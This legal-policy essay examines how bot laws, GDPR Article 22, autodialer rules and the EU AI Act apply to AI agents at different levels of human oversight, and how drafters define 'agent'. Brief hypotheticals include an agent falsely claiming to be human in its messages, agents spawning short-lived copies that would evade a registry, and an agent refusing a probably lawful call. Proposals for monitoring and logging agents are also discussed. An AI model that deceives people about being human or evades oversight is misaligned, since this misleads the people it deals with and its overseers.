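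The statute doesn't explain "substantially all" or "the result of a person". ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, made this point with the example of a semi-automated customer-service account. AI agents make both phrases harder to apply. The definition covers the account as a whole, and personal agents often work inside accounts that people also use. Suppose Dana has typed 200 messages from her account on an online marketplace, and her agent then sends 30 to piano sellers. The agent wrote 13% of the account's messages, so the account isn't a bot, even if the agent claims to be human in all 30.

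A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have required all bots to identify themselves, whatever their purpose, and to answer truthfully when asked. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) records that the bill's author agreed to limit it to bots that operate autonomously, "thereby exempting those with some form of human oversight". The committee compared this to a 2024 law under which AI-written messages to patients need no disclaimer if a licensed health worker has read them. The 2024 exemption is stricter because someone must read each message, whereas "some form of human oversight" could describe an employee who glances at a dashboard once an hour. The bill stalled in committee that August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025).

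### What courts have made of "solely"

The test in the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), looks even easier to avoid. Article 22 restricts "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly agrees. Read literally, the article would not cover a decision that involved even one human keystroke.

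In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. SCHUFA could say that the bank, not SCHUFA, had refused the loan, and the bank could say that its decision wasn't solely automated because an employee made it. The court noted that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would otherwise be "a risk of circumventing" the article.

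Nobody disputed that a machine had produced the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, so the judgment broadened the meaning of "decision" more than that of "solely". It also relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave, and would be harder to apply to a bank that overrode one score in three. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

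The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered "solely" more directly in April 2023, when it reviewed Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had taken part, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic. EU data-protection regulators had taken the same position in 2018 guidance, which requires a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

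### One agent at four levels of oversight

Suppose an online stockbroker with customers in California and Ireland runs one AI agent. The agent messages prospective customers from an account on a social network, decides who may borrow money to buy shares, texts customers from the firm's list, and places orders on exchanges. An employee might approve every step, approve 500 steps at once, watch with the ability to step in, or be absent.

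| Test | Approves each step | Approves a batch | Can step in | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot law, for the messages | Probably not a bot | Unclear | Probably a bot | A bot |
| GDPR, for refusing loans | Not "solely" automated if the review is real | "Solely" automated unless the employee considers each case | "Solely" automated | "Solely" automated |
| FCC's 2020 human-intervention ruling, for the texts | Not an autodialer | Little protection | No protection | No protection |
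| *Duguid*'s autodialer definition, for the texts | Not an autodialer | Not an autodialer | Not an autodialer | Not an autodialer |
| Artificial-voice rule, if the agent phones a mobile instead | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| EU trading rules as ESMA reads them, for the orders | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The results in the last three rows don't change with the employee's role, because they depend on the use of a number generator, the type of voice, and whether a computer sets the price or quantity. The results in the first three rows change somewhere between the first and third columns, so a firm that wants to avoid one of those rules has a reason to add employee clicks.

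Suppose the employee has to confirm 2,000 loan refusals in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. That would be enough time under the FCC's ruling, which depends only on whether a person sent each text, regardless of how much thought went into it. The firm could make a similar argument under the bot law, since a message that an employee approved is arguably "the result of a person". The GDPR is stricter, and an employee who doesn't have time to read the applicant's file probably wouldn't count as reviewing the refusal.

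The ability to step in counts for little under every test in the table, although many companies advertise it. An employee who can stop the agent but never looks at a particular loan plays no part in refusing it. AB 410 might have been the exception, depending on how a court read "autonomously".

### Closing the gap that a token click opens

Some drafters have made a person's click irrelevant, as ESMA did for share orders and the FCC did for soundboard calls. Others have defined what the person must do. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". California's privacy regulator adopted more detailed rules in 2025 for important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs. Under these rules, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it along with other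 relevant information, and have the authority to change the result.

A firm will usually claim that its reviewers meet such a standard. Its records of how long reviewers spent on each case and what share of results they changed would help a regulator check that claim. If reviewers approved 40,000 refusals in a row, either the agent was nearly perfect or the reviewers did little to check its decisions.

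California's SB 947, which the governor signed in 2026, restricts employers' use of automated systems to "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions such as dismissals, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*. Because the law covers systems that assist a person, an employer can't avoid it by having a manager click to approve each decision, but the same wording could also cover a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject in 2025, and HR Dive quotes his complaint that it burdened firms using "even the most innocuous tools".

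The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose when they use AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher can still review the text superficially, but it can't then blame the software for errors.

### The EU AI Act: interacting and generating

The AI Act regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input "how to generate outputs" that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Because the definition allows varying levels of autonomy, it covers both agents that ask permission at every step and agents that never ask.

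The definition excludes other software mainly through the word "infers". The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A dialer that counts upwards from 555-0100 is therefore not an AI system, and neither is a ticket bot that follows a fixed script. A law on nuisance calls that used this definition would cover an agent phoning one restaurant but not a sequential dialer that calls every bed in a hospital.

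Article 50 sets out transparency duties and, unlike California's bot law, separates interacting with people from producing content:

- The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that other software can detect it as artificial.

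When Dana's agent phones a restaurant, both duties apply. The owner must learn that the caller is an AI, and the synthetic voice must carry a mark that the owner can't hear. Both duties fall on the agent's provider, so Dana doesn't have to do anything. If the agent orders a kettle from an online shop, no person is talking to it, so the first duty has little to apply to. Article 50 doesn't address spending limits or repeated orders.

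The EU AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that this was deliberate, because the Act regulates systems and not ways of building them. They classify agents by what the agents do. A customer-service agent mainly falls under Article 50, while one that screens job applicants is high-risk, and its provider has to meet far heavier requirements. The stockbroker's agent would be high-risk when judging whether people can repay a loan, but subject only to Article 50 when chatting. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything the agent does, the data it uses, and the people it affects.

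That is sensible advice, but it leaves providers to interpret the Act with little help. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and its help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary".

### Definitions of an agent

Other bodies have tried to define agents directly, and they disagree about what makes one. A research paper published in February 2026 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which it describes as several agents working together. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven government, international and private texts and found the same idea in reports from the European Commission and the EU's data-protection supervisor. Guidance in New Zealand and New South Wales doesn't require agentic AI to involve more than one agent. The table applies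 some of these definitions to Dana's single shopping assistant.

| Text | Operative words | Does it cover Dana's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard, on "AI agent" | "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals" | Yes, and arguably a thermostat |
| OECD (2026) on "AI agents" | "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy" | Yes |
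| OECD (2026) on "agentic AI" | "composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents" | No |
| New Zealand guidance (2025) | "designing its workflow and using available tools" | Yes |
| New South Wales guidance (2025) | "adapts continuously through learning" | Doubtful |

The New South Wales wording is doubtful because, as Osmond and Jego explain, the model inside a typical agent doesn't change once it is in use. Apparent learning usually comes from software that fetches saved notes and adds them to the model's instructions. They also object to words such as "reason" and "decide", which they think focus regulators on a machine's supposed judgment. They would rather regulators looked at the engineering choices that limit what the software can do, such as which accounts it can open. They define an agent as a model running in a loop with tools. The model produces text, other software turns the text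 into an action, and the result goes back to the model.

The point about tools is good, since an agent that can't reach Dana's bank account can't empty it. But the paper's own proposed definition refers to a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which uses much of the vocabulary the paper criticizes. The paper also rejects the idea that autonomy has levels too quickly. It describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation between the model's text and the action. A company can require that confirmation for purchases but not searches, or only for purchases above $50, so autonomy does come in degrees.

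American legislatures have mostly defined things other than AI agents, such as chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) sorts state bills on therapy chatbots into those that depend on what the maker intended the system for and those that depend on whether a user could reasonably believe they were getting treatment. California enacted a law on customer-service chatbots in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), and another California bill, SB 1159, became law two days later (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The March version of SB 1159 included "autonomous agents" in a list of things that don't count as a "person" under open-government laws (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1159*, 2026). The drafters could leave the term undefined because the list ends with all other nonhuman entities.

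### The fight over SB 1106

SB 1106 was a California bill whose main purpose was to define "agentic artificial intelligence", and the argument over its wording shows the drafting problem well. The June 2026 version covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose results involve chance, if it could do three things:

- pursue goals with several steps by dividing up or delegating the work
- carry out actions, such as making purchases or running code
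- get outside its own computer network or command system, or its user's.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, supported the bill but asked for a different definition. It argued that "stochastic" describes today's language models and would exempt equally risky systems that work differently. An enforcer would also have to prove how random a system was, and a system that met the first two parts of the bill's definition but not the third would not be covered. However, the Center's alternative required "multiple coordinated AI agents" and so would have left out Dana's agent.

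The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad". It argued in its analysis, *SB 1106* (2026), that a definition will last longer if it describes what a system does rather than how it does it. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, supplied a replacement that covers an AI system that can pursue "multistep or abstract goals" by breaking them into tasks, adjust its behavior "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and "act in the world". The replacement excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and can neither send data over a network nor run commands on a computer.

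The replacement depends on what a system "can" do. An agent that asks Dana before every purchase is still covered if a setting would let it stop asking, so requiring a token click doesn't exempt it. But "can" raises the same dispute as "capacity" did in the autodialer definition, because a court would have to decide how much reconfiguration a system could need and still count as one that "can" act alone. The replacement's list of examples also ends with "operating outside its own", apparently missing a noun, and the July text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) still ends that way.

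The Senate had passed the bill 39–0 with no registered opposition, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) notes that the session ended on 31 August, so the bill appears to have died. The Center had said that it would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026) reports that in July the Congressional Research Service knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI.

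### Precise or neutral

Precise technical definitions are supposed to give fair notice, because a firm can more easily check whether its dialer contains a number generator than whether its software has "a degree of autonomy". The California committee doubted that they do, because businesses and courts shouldn't have to "parse highly technical questions about system design" to learn whether a law applies. Technical wording gives good notice to engineers but rather poor notice to others, such as a furniture chain that rents an agent and is unlikely to know whether it is stochastic.

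Technical wording also becomes outdated, and so does general wording that legislators copy from an old source. Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026), a bill written to define AI and sent to the governor, describes it as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The OECD used nearly those words in 2019, but in 2023 it dropped "human-defined" and added "content" to the list of outputs. The Mississippi wording fits a loan-scoring program better than a chatbot that writes poems. The definition in Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* follows the OECD's newer version.

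Technology-neutral definitions last longer. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) describes the AI Act's definition as future-proof and, surprisingly, technology neutral. But such definitions also cover ordinary software, which drafters then have to exclude. California's definition of an "automated decision system", for example, expressly excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases. If a useful program is missing from such a list, it is exempt only if a court interprets the definition sensibly.

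The committee argued for starting broad anyway, because legislators can narrow a general term for a particular law more easily than they can widen a narrow one. California's general definition of AI appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months of taking effect, and a bad definition would have spread to the same sections.

In a 2010 article on surveillance law, the legal scholar Paul Ohm argued instead for statutes tied to specific technologies. Such a statute forces the legislature to debate the next technology, whereas a neutral statute extends government power to new tools without a vote. This argument is strong for police powers but weaker for consumer protection, where delay usually favors whoever is making the calls. Congress has never updated the autodialer definition.

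Some drafters combine the two approaches. The AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a precise threshold that the European Commission can change without a new act. The UK has tried to avoid the question of definition. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) quote the statement in a 2022 government paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", but they think the UK's legal framework for AI agents needs updating.

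### Proposals for registering, tracking and restraining agents

Scholars have also proposed duties specific to agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues suggested identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of agents, and logs of what they did. Pattison and colleagues would have agents declare their purpose and whom they act for, and have websites disclose how they treat agents. The main objection, which Chan and colleagues discuss, is privacy. A log of everything Dana's agent does would record much of Dana's life, and the firms that keep such logs gain power over the people in them.

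Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a public registry that links each agent to a legally responsible person and provides a way to revoke the agent's authority. Businesses would admit only registered agents. A shop left with 36 unwanted chairs, or a restaurant getting forty calls a day, would then know whom to contact. But an agent can start thousands of short-lived copies of itself, and whoever runs the registry would have to decide whether each copy needs an entry. Scammers won't register, and Dana might not either if she runs free software on her laptop. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits.

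Their definition of an AI agent also has the token-click problem seen in autodialer law. It covers systems that select and take actions "without a human approving each action", so an operator whose user taps "OK" at every step could argue that it has nothing to register.

A third proposal, made by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the idea to treaties, with a model that considers whether an action is lawful before taking it. Osmond and Jego object that a model's legal reasoning is only predicted text, and that the reliable way to stop an unlawful action is to deny the software access to the tool it would use. A firm can do both. A fixed limit on access is better at stopping an agent from emptying a bank account,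 but it is less useful when an action's legality depends on the facts.

If Dana's call to the restaurant reaches the owner's mobile, it is probably but not certainly lawful. An agent built to avoid any risk of breaking the law would refuse, and Dana would have to phone herself. If the agent were built to accept a small risk, it would make the call, and the owner could still sue Dana for $500.
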